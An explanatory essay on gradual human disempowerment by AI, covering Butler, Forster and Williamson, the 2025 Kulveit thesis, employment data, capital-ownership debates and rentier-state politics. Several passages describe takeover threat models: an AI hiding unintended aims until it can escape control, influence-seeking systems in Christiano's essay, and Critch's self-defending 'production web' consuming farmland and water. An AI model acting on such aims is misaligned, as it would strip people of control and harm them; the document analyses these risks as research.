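# Human obsolescence without organised resistance, and the fail-safes proposed against it

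## The scenario and where the idea comes from

Human obsolescence means that machines do everything people were needed for, better or more cheaply, so that nothing depends on people any longer. Writers have imagined it since the 1860s, often as the result of a long decline without a war. Since 2025, a small body of research has treated it as a practical risk of artificial intelligence (AI).

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, an article from the autumn of 2026, uses a hammer factory to illustrate how human obsolescence could come about. It puts the reader in charge of Hammer Co., which employs people to make the hammers, manage production, sell the product and do the accounts. Then a technology company brings out robots that make hammers faster, all night, for far less than the wage bill, along with software that can run the office. The owner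 has known the workers' families for years and doesn't want to sack anybody. But a competitor buys the robots, and most customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it. The owner replaces the staff because the firm would otherwise go under. In the full scenario, the same thing happens at every firm and in every job. This happens without any machine disobeying an order, and a decent employer in the owner's position might do the same.

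*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this kind of process its current name. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small handovers to machines, without a seizure of power. In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but no longer steer events. They might live on dividends or a state income while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to build and for whom. Strong growth figures could hide the change. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs, despite high measured output, because machines outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

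People can be obsolete without being disempowered. A pensioner may be of no use to any employer and still have a vote that counts. It is much less clear whether humanity as a whole could keep its influence if employers no longer needed anyone, and most of the dispute is about this question.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it loses both its influence over where civilisation is heading and every realistic way of getting that influence back. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, since people may keep the final say, other systems to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. A population that is alive, healthy and rich could still be permanently disempowered under this definition. Anyone who predicts this outcome needs evidence that people can't undo their delegation to machines, not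 just that they delegate a lot.

Organised resistance means collective action with members, aims and a plan, such as a strike, a party, a campaign or a revolt. Disliking AI in private or telling a pollster so does not count. A fail-safe is an arrangement that leaves people safe and in charge when other protections fail. Railway air brakes, for example, clamp on when the pressure drops, so a burst hose stops the train. An off switch is the obvious candidate for AI, but the main difficulty with it had been described in print by 1863.

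### How it differs from a takeover or a coup

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns a machine takeover. In this scenario, an AI system acquires aims that its makers did not intend, hides them while it is weak, and then abruptly escapes human control. If that is the danger, the remedy is to make AI systems honest and obedient, which researchers call alignment.

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI systems always follow human directions. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes such a sequence. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Both gain power this way, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the AI systems' strategy was better. Government officials discover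 that they don't understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. Signs of drift appear only after that, as the systems pursue measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. Better obedience would not have prevented any of this, and Kulveit and colleagues accordingly hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not sufficient.

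A seizure of power by a few people using machines is a different danger from gradual disempowerment. In a seizure, a president, a general or the head of an AI company gains power by using machines to replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. Gradual disempowerment may have no lasting human winners, since the board that prospered with its AI systems ends up unable to overrule them. It could still make a seizure easier, because a state that automates its army to save money also removes people who might have refused a plotter's orders.

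Nobody knows how likely the slow version is. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about it and gives several reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might help people through the problem. Systems that aren't scheming against anyone may never cause a catastrophe, even if people lose some influence to them. And some outcomes that fit the description could look like a utopia, with people flourishing while benevolent machines manage things.

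### From Butler to Bill Joy

The idea predates the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a New Zealand newspaper, The Press of Christchurch, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, wrote it under the name "Cellarius". He describes machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, whose most imposing specimen so far is the engine room of the steamship *Great Eastern*. In his account, usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He argues that people are building humanity's successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

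The letter then becomes oddly cheerful. Butler predicts that humans will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and will probably be better off tame than they were wild. The machines will treat humans kindly because they need them to supply fuel, make repairs and, above all, build more machines. He adds that this holds only until machines can reproduce without help.

Butler then calls for war to the death and the destruction of every machine of every sort. If readers reply that this is impossible, he says, they prove that the mischief is already done and that people are "not only enslaved but are absolutely acquiescent" in their bondage. The letter is half a joke, and it is too quick to infer slavery from dependence. People could not give up farming tomorrow either, yet few would call themselves slaves to it. But Butler had found the weak point of every off switch, which is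 that it protects people only if they can manage without the machine it turns off.

Butler recalled in a later preface that this letter was the first part of *Erewhon* he wrote. The novel, published in 1872, contains the earliest full statement of the idea, in chapters where a traveller reads a treatise on machines by a scholar of an imaginary country. The scholar expects the change to come too gradually to offend anyone's sense of what they are due, so people and machines will never fight. He thinks most people will accept any arrangement that feeds and clothes them more cheaply. But his countrymen do resist. Persuaded by his warning, they destroy every kind of machine that has been in use for less than 271 years, and fight a long civil war over it.

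E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes what happens to people's abilities when a machine provides for them. Humanity lives underground, each person alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Nobody conquers these people. When the authorities abolish the respirators that allow visits to the surface, a few lecturers complain that they have lost access to their subject, then find that they can lecture just as well from other people's lectures. The narrator does not blame the Central Committee, which only yields to pressures with no clear source. The people who understood the whole Machine have died. Each of their successors has mastered part of the directions they left, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

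The story shows in detail how complaint fails to become resistance. When gasping sighs begin to spoil the music, listeners protest to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward their complaints. After a while they hear the sighs as part of the melody. They get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water in the same way. People are angry when the beds stop arriving, but they sympathise once the Committee confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. All that remains of an earlier "Great Rebellion" is a heap of bones around the exits, which the authorities have left there as a lesson.

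At the end of Forster's story, the Machine breaks down and nearly everyone dies, so the danger he describes is dependence on something no one can repair. Humans would be obsolete if the Machine kept running and did not need them. Kuno, the story's rebel, sees that possibility too when he says that "if it could work without us, it would let us die."

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, is a story about machines that do work without us. In a small town, a man named Underhill sells clumsy household androids. A rival business opens with small black humanoids whose motto is to serve, obey and guard men from harm. The humanoids offer every home a free trial and ask customers to sign over their property in exchange for service. Within a day or so, one of Underhill's salesmen has resigned because his own humanoid tells him he no longer has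 to work. A customer brings back an android bought the week before and wants a refund. The bank refuses Underhill further credit, having just received a large deposit from his competitor. The drugstore clerk is a humanoid, and so is the officer who pulls Underhill over for running a stop light. Underhill refuses to sign, but this makes no difference because so many others have a reason to accept.

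Williamson's ending is harsher than the gradual handover that precedes it. The humanoids forbid anything that might be dangerous and operate on the brains of people who cannot be happy under their care. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. By then the story is about coercion, though the machines have always followed their instructions. Its lasting contribution is the first half, where the people of a town give up control by accepting free trials and signing agreements.

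Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, proposed the idea outside fiction. In a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he argued that machines which had begun to think would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way that *Erewhon* describes. He did predict opposition, chiefly from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and joked that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a radio talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep machines subservient, but added that humans should still feel greatly humbled as a species. Scholars still disagree about how serious he was. He said very little about how the machines would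 take control.

*Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring and heirs, a succession that Moravec welcomed. His later book *Robot* compares people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after slightly more efficient mammals arrived from the north. Moravec reasoned that in a completely free market, competition among robot industries would price people out of the necessities of life, although governments could tax those industries to keep people in comfort, perhaps for a long while.

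The passage from *Robot* reached a wide public through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the magazine *Wired*. Bill Joy was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, he read a long quotation that troubled him, then turned the page and learned that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still felt obliged to answer the argument.

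In Kaczynski's argument, people let machines make more and more decisions simply because the results are better. As society grows more complex, the decisions that keep it running eventually become too difficult for humans to understand. The machines are then in effective control, although people never chose to surrender power and the machines never seized it. As in Butler's satire, nobody can turn the machines off, because people depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

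Kaczynski also considered the case in which humans keep control. He thought a tiny elite would hold it and would not need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate the rest, while a kindly one might look after them as domestic animals, with hobbies and psychological treatment. Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, who seemed at peace with the prospect. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. In Forster's story, the disaster happens because people get used to things.

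### The thesis of 2025

None of these writers quite explains why a society that runs well should stop running for the benefit of its people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people because they needed them. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers and soldiers. People influence institutions openly through votes, strikes and boycotts, but being needed has given them constant influence, without anyone having to intend it. Even the cruellest regimes relied on people and tended to collapse when they failed to support them. If machines can fill every role, institutions will no longer need people, and votes, strikes and boycotts will lose much of their force.

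Kulveit and colleagues concede that this hidden support is hard to recognise, because no one has ever seen a society without it. That also makes their thesis hard to test. It is an argument about incentives, and it also depends on the claims that competition would push people out of nearly every role and that people would not band together in time to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and fight back by arguing that each system people might use to defend themselves is under pressure from the others. For example, companies that profit from automation spend the proceeds on swaying governments and public opinion.

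For most of its history, the argument was about machines that nobody could build. As of December 2026, AI systems solve mathematical problems that had stumped specialists for decades, write working software, and complete many tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Meta, Google and OpenAI offer the public assistants that take over everyday work and errands. Robots that can match people at physical labour in general do not exist yet, so Hammer Co.'s factory floor is still imaginary, but its accounts department is much closer to reality.

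## How competition pushes people out of the economy

People hold their place in the economy by doing most of the work and buying most of what it produces. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues use. Consumer spending depends on pay, because most people can only spend what they earn. Office workers can buy coffee because an employer needs their work, and most of the farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who supply it also work for wages. If employers stopped needing people, people would lose this income, and the economy would make whatever the remaining buyers wanted.

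### From one job to a whole industry

The process begins when a machine can do one job as well as the person who holds it, for less money. Machines have done this for centuries without making people obsolete. Power looms replaced hand weavers, and calculators replaced people who did sums for a living. But people still had to decide what to weave and which sums were worth doing, and new jobs came from those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may break this pattern, because a system that can do nearly any mental work can take the new jobs as well. The rest of the process depends on this premise, because if machines cannot do some large class of paid work, people keep earning and the process stalls.

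Next, one firm adopts the machine, its costs fall and it cuts its prices. Its rivals then face the same choice as the owner of Hammer Co. Kulveit and colleagues call this competitive pressure, and they apply it to decisions as well as to labour, since a company that has a person check every investment will be slower than one that lets its AI systems decide. The pressure varies in strength. A maker of car parts that sells to the world market might have to adopt the machine within a year or two, while a state school, or a village baker with loyal customers, could hold out for much longer.

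Firms can also add machines faster than people can learn to do the same work. Training one accountant takes years, but a company with a good accounting system can run ten thousand copies of it as soon as it has paid for the computers. Kulveit and colleagues expect this scalability to draw investors towards firms that can grow without hiring. The law also favours machines, through what they call governance gaps. Employers must observe the minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for their workers, while software carries few such costs. A firm can therefore gain by replacing a worker with a slightly worse machine.

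The remaining incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, takes effect before the machine is good enough to do the job. Firms stop training people for work they expect to automate, and students stop preparing for it, so fewer skilled people are left to compete with the machine when it arrives. Some employers already behave like this. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) mentions an IT services firm that paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead. Kurir's *Veštačka inteligencija već menja tržište rada, ali ne onako kako se očekivalo!* (2026), a Serbian news report, cites an estimate by the research company Gartner that employers outside China and India put off creating or filling about 1.3 million jobs in 2026 because they were unsure how AI would change their needs. This total can only be a rough guess. Gartner also surveyed 110 heads of human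 resources, and 22% of them said that at least one leader in their organisation had stopped hiring for certain entry-level posts because of AI.

Wages can fall even in the jobs that people keep. No employer will pay a person much more than the price of a machine that does the same work, and people who have lost their jobs compete for the ones that are left.

### Employment in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used ADP's monthly records to compare workers of different ages in occupations more or less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to their peers, after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms. The August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers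 up to June 2026, estimates that employment in this group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. It also finds that the gap has widened steadily for a year. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide job losses.

Firms have opened this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, and less by letting them go. Employment has fallen mostly in occupations where AI substitutes for human tasks, and is flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do their work. The slowdown in hiring is roughly what the mechanism predicts for an early stage, since an employer who likes his staff can choose not to replace those who leave instead of sacking anyone. It is also a concrete example of the training problem, because if firms hire fewer beginners now, there may be fewer experienced programmers in 2040.

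Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Higher interest rates are an obvious rival explanation, which Axios favoured in January 2026, when businesses were telling the Federal Reserve that AI had so far had a limited effect on employment. But the revised study finds that the gap persists after controlling for how exposed jobs are to interest-rate increases.

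Unemployment figures show a similar pattern in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. The rate at which people in these occupations lose their jobs has not risen relative to others, but they take longer to find new ones. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) also finds that the chance of finding work has fallen further in highly exposed occupations. However, their companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), finds that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall since mid-2023, so AI cannot be the only thing holding back hiring.

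The best evidence on the other side comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). It uses the main US household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work, to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. If AI were shutting recent graduates out, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise. Including people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to graduate unemployment, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because many graduates work in occupations with little exposure to AI, and a household survey could miss a modest change in a small group. But it rules out the collapse in graduate employment that some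 executives had predicted for that summer.

Employers outside the United States report a similar pattern. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, as Kurir reported in *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru* (2026). Among employers who use AI, 11% had cut staff over the past year and 39% had added staff. Of those whose cuts were influenced by AI, 47% said the cuts had hurt early-career workers more than experienced ones, and 9% said the reverse. So far, competition has made it harder for some people to enter the workforce but has not pushed people out of the economy, and growing firms that adopt AI still hire.

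### Firms that trade with one another

When machines replace only clerks and junior programmers, people still run the firm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described what happens when machines take over the decisions too in his influential 2019 essay "What failure looks like". He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can learn by trial and error what gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning makes people much better at achieving measurable goals, so firms and governments give their systems measurable substitutes for what they care about, such as profit for a company or the number of reported crimes for a police force.

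For a while, people notice when a target goes wrong and correct it. As the economy grows more complex, the corrections become too hard for people to work out, so machines take these over too, again with measurable targets. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people are getting richer and informed observers can reasonably dispute whether the machines' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Some states slow this process and fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper".

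The essay's second half concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and stop cooperating after some shock, which is closer to a takeover. Both halves describe what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems do what people intend, though Christiano thought the researchers were more likely to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence even if the systems do what their developers want.

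Two years later, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described the economy that such firms might form. In this scenario, technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their entire job, including settling quarrels among the staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they increasingly deal with each other. Mining, construction, property and utility companies, together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, form a "production web" that needs no input from firms outside it. The remaining workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

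Critch then explains why nobody intervenes. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so harm is almost impossible to prove under competition law based on consumer welfare. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are bad for them, the facilities are well defended and everyone's basic needs depend on them. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

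Critch tells the story again with engineers replaced before managers, and then with banks that automate to avoid falling behind. In the banking version, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the web's business. Their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. All of these stories end the same way because the pressure to produce more, faster, applies to whoever holds each position. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others carry on, and the straggler soon hurries to catch up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to stop one member from going. Likewise, shutting down a single company or correcting a single AI system would leave the same pressure on the next one.

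The production web argument has a gap, because a fully automated firm could obey its shareholders and pay its profits to people while trading within the web as fast as any other firm. Slow firms lose to competitors, but paying dividends does not make a firm slow. People who can't do any useful work could still own shares in these firms, so the outcome depends on whether income from ownership can replace wages.

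### Wages when machines can do any job

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy. The model assumes that computing power can eventually do every kind of economically useful work, using robots where the work is physical, and that its supply grows without limit. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work does not, and might include live performance, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. In the model, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them, and some supplementary work may stay with people alone.

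People still earn wages in this world. Computing power is scarce, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses, and the wage can't exceed the value of the computing power that would replace that person. Within that limit, the argument from comparative advantage still applies: people and machines can gain from trade, just as two countries can even if one is better at everything. But if people alone did some bottleneck task, their fixed numbers would hold back the whole economy, and it would be profitable to build machines for that task too.

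Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Let Q be the world's computing power and H the amount needed to replicate everything that people can do. Labour's share of output is at most H / (Q + H), and because H is fixed, this limit shrinks as Q grows. Restrepo values one human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second and cites an estimate that computing power could one day reach 10⁵⁴, which would leave labour with less than a trillionth of a trillionth of output. This could be far off, since the 2023 estimate that Restrepo uses puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second. Eight billion human brains, even at the low figure, come to about 8,000 times as much.

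A tiny share of an enormous output can still be a decent living. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before the machines came, because a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce things the old way. The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the separated workers also need land and energy, they have to bid against machines for them, and the guarantee no longer holds. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because machines would help expand the supply of both. Kulveit and colleagues' absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford the basics in a booming economy, could happen only if Restrepo is wrong about this.

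A high total does not protect each worker, either. If computing power is the bottleneck during the transition, wages adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, a job can vanish as soon as someone works out how to automate it. The pay of workers who did that job may drop overnight, while those whose jobs have not yet been automated earn a temporary premium.

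Economic theory doesn't settle how many people would have jobs, because models with different assumptions give quite different results. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* accounts for the time and effort it takes workers and firms to find each other, and fits its model to US data. In one possible outcome, productivity more than triples and employment eventually falls by 23%, with half the loss in the first five years. In another, AI grows without limit and employment hardly changes. Restrepo's result about income shares is more robust because it assumes only a fixed human workforce and an unlimited supply of machines that can do the same work. Under those assumptions, most income goes to whoever owns the computing power.

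### Living as owners

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, regards this last point as the flaw in the argument for economic disempowerment. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would still own the machines. If AI systems are paid nothing, all income is income from capital and goes to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, because anyone can build more computers and run more copies. If they earn more than that, governments could tax the surplus at over 50% and give it to people. The owners wouldn't need to be clever, because superhuman AI systems could invest for them.

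Davidson also questions whether competition would lead to machines owning property. An owner who wants to beat the market can let AI systems make as much money as possible, without checking on them, and still keep the proceeds. Letting the machines own property would not make the firm any faster. Davidson does expect economic power to become concentrated among a few people, and considers that a serious danger. But he guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what they are told, are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

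Beren Millidge had answered this the year before in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares people who own everything at the start of the AI economy to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, controlled the government, and were well placed to make the huge investments that industry needed. But within one or two centuries they had become a minor force at best, and in many countries this happened peacefully.

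Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks the landowners failed for reasons that would apply again. The valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms. Nobody could buy a share of all these firms in advance, just as no index fund today holds every start-up. Landlords could take nearly everything a tenant farmer produced because they knew what a field would yield, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field would yield, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. If newcomers take just 1% of the old owners' remaining share in each round of investment, that share halves in about 69 rounds, and rapid growth makes the rounds come faster. Finally, shareholders have never had much control over managers who know the business better, and they would have less over managers who think faster than they do.

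None of this has to make people poor. Millidge expects living standards to rise for a long time while humanity's share of the economy shrinks over decades or even centuries.

The analogy has a serious flaw. The industrialists who displaced the aristocracy were people, with the right to own factories and leave them to their children. AI systems have no such right, so money can only pass to them if the law changes or they find ways round it. In the discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that if AI systems reliably serve their owners, people would be like aristocrats who had a matching share of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Such aristocrats would probably have kept their position. Others in the discussion disagreed about whether the real aristocrats had lost. Many noble heirs are still rich,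 but those who live off their land are a tiny remnant of a large class. In an earlier essay, *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano reached the opposite conclusion to Millidge, writing that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world, but that the distribution shortly after human-level AI arrives might last for a very long time.

In the comments under the post, Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson by citing Millidge's argument about the difficulty of investing in everything. He added that property and taxation both depend on a state to enforce them. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. That is true, but people who lose their savings today can go back to work, while in an economy without wages they would have no other way to support themselves.

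Kulveit also argued that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its forerunners go back to about the 13th century, when the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The present king has no real say in either. The example shows that a title can last centuries longer than the power that came with it. But it is weaker evidence for a quiet loss of control than it looks, because Parliament took these powers from the Crown through a long series of conflicts, during which one king was executed.

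An example with invented numbers shows how people could lose control of most wealth while growing richer. Suppose that people direct 95% of all wealth and machines 5%, and that the human part grows continuously by 5% a year and the machine part by 15%. The two parts are equal after about 29 years (the natural logarithm of 95/5, which is 2.94, divided by the difference in growth rates, 0.10). People do not feel poorer at that point, because their own wealth has more than quadrupled. After another 29 years, machines direct 95% of all wealth.

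The result depends on the ten-point gap lasting for decades. If the gap were one point, reaching the halfway mark would take nearly three centuries. If people could hire the same machines and earn the same returns, as Davidson expects, most of the reason for a gap would disappear. Some gap might remain, because people live on their income, while a fund run by machines can reinvest everything. A tax could also limit the machine share. If the state took half of the machines' gains each year and gave the money to people who reinvested it, the machine share would rise to 25% and stay there.

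The legal point weakens Millidge's case less than it seems to, because machines could direct wealth that people still own. People could legally own all the wealth in the example, and the machine part would be the part whose owners no longer decide, or no longer understand, what it does. Davidson, trying to build the best case for the other side, imagines people coming to accept an AI system spending resources on its own projects, while the investors who insist on keeping control become a shrinking minority. That would require a change in people's beliefs as well as competition.

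On the evidence so far, Davidson is right that competition alone gives no good reason to expect every owner to lose out. But his argument covers only people who own a lot of capital, and most people own little. Ownership also tends to become more concentrated. The economist Philip Trammell, drawing on the work of Thomas Piketty, notes that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Among America's largest university endowments, for example, the larger ones earned higher returns. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that concentrated ownership drives inequality only to the extent that capital earns a large share of all income. Wages currently reduce this effect. In Restrepo's economy, wages would be a tiny share of income, and anyone without capital who wanted more than a capped wage would depend on money from the state.

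## How citizens lose their hold over the state

States have needed their people to pay taxes, fight, staff the administration and obey the law. This has given people leverage, meaning the harm they can do by withdrawing their labour, taxes, obedience or votes.

### Taxes, soldiers, officials and compliance

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers built up their states mainly to fight wars. A war cost more than a king's own estates brought in, so he had to get money from people who could hide it, delay payment or rebel. Bargaining with them was often cheaper than using force, and through it parliaments gained a say over taxes. After the French Revolution, states increasingly replaced hired soldiers with mass armies of their own citizens, and had to bargain with ordinary families too. The sociologist Göran Therborn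 observed that many countries became democracies just after a war. A government that has armed millions of its citizens has good reason to listen to them, at least while they remain armed.

Being useful to a ruler helped people only when they could also refuse the ruler's demands. Russia's tsars needed their serfs for grain and recruits but gave them very little in return, because landlords and troops could force the serfs to obey.

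Rulers have needed officials and everyday obedience as well. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch some 16 million people, and the regime had to keep those staff loyal. In Britain, millions of people failed to pay the poll tax, and in 1991 the government announced it would scrap the tax.

Machines could eventually supply all four. A state could tax AI companies instead of wages, and use drones and robots as soldiers and police. Software could assess claims, issue permits and read intercepted messages. If the payment system deducts a tax automatically, people cannot withhold it. No government has come close to this, and every army and ministry still depends on people.

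*How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The legal right to vote may well survive, but a vote can remove a defeated government that refuses to leave only if officials, judges and soldiers stop obeying that government. Once machines do their jobs, the result depends on whose instructions the machines follow.

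### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will give other states similar incentives. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools and honest courts, because educated and secure people earn more. A government that relies on oil revenue needs to invest only enough to extract and export the oil. If most revenue came from AI companies, spending on people would bring in little. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in many mineral-rich countries. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger, since oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

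Tax records would show this change as it happened. According to Drago and Laine, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison favours Oman because it was exporting oil by the late 1960s, decades before Equatorial Guinea found its large fields. Norway has saved over $300,000 per citizen in its oil fund. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is wrong to describe most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject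 poverty.

Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its strong democracy and capable civil service, which predated the oil. A reader objected in a LessWrong discussion of *the intelligence curse an essay series* that Norway and the Congo, another of their examples, differ in too many other ways to prove this. That is fair, though Drago and Laine also cite a study of many countries, in which most became less democratic after finding oil but those already fairly democratic did not. This finding is encouraging for today's rich democracies, but Norway still raises most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs its people for nearly everything else.

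Oman was generous to its citizens although it was not a democracy. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute its generosity to the ruler's fear of revolt, and Sultan Qaboos did come to power during a rebellion in 1970. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but doubt that it offers much hope, because a ruler can withdraw favours once the danger has passed. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt much less dangerous to rulers.

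### When revolt pays

In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite governs a poor majority and receives a share θ of all income. A revolution takes everything from the elite but destroys a share μ of the country's output. The poor have 1 − θ of the original output if they stay quiet and 1 − μ if they revolt. The poor therefore gain from revolting when θ > μ, that is, when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output a revolution would destroy.

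Suppose that 10 rich people and 90 poor people produce 900 units a year, and that a revolution would destroy half of this output. If the rich take 40%, each poor person has 6 units and would have 5 after a revolution, so the poor would lose by revolting. Automation then raises the rich's share to 80%. Each poor person now has 2 units and would still have 5 after a revolution, which is a strong motive to revolt. But if the rich also acquire automated forces, and defeating them would destroy 85% of output, a revolution would leave each poor person with 1.5 units, less than the 2 they already have.

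Automated forces also make a revolt more likely to fail, which the simple model leaves out. Suppose that a revolt destroys half of output, as before, and that rebels who fail now lose half their income. When the rich hold 80%, a rebel gains 3 units by succeeding and loses 1 by failing, so revolt raises expected income if its chance of success is above one in four. When the rich hold 95%, a chance of about one in nineteen is enough. Automation prevents revolt only if it reduces the chance of success faster than it raises the reward.

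These calculations leave out the risk of prison or death and count only shares of income. If output grew a hundredfold, a 5% share could make everyone comfortable, and comfortable people would have a lot to lose by fighting for more. Unemployment has the opposite effect. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that unrest is more likely when people have little to lose by it, as in a recession. Unemployed people lose no wages by joining a protest, though they can't go on strike. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticises this approach for inferring what people will do from what would benefit them as a group.

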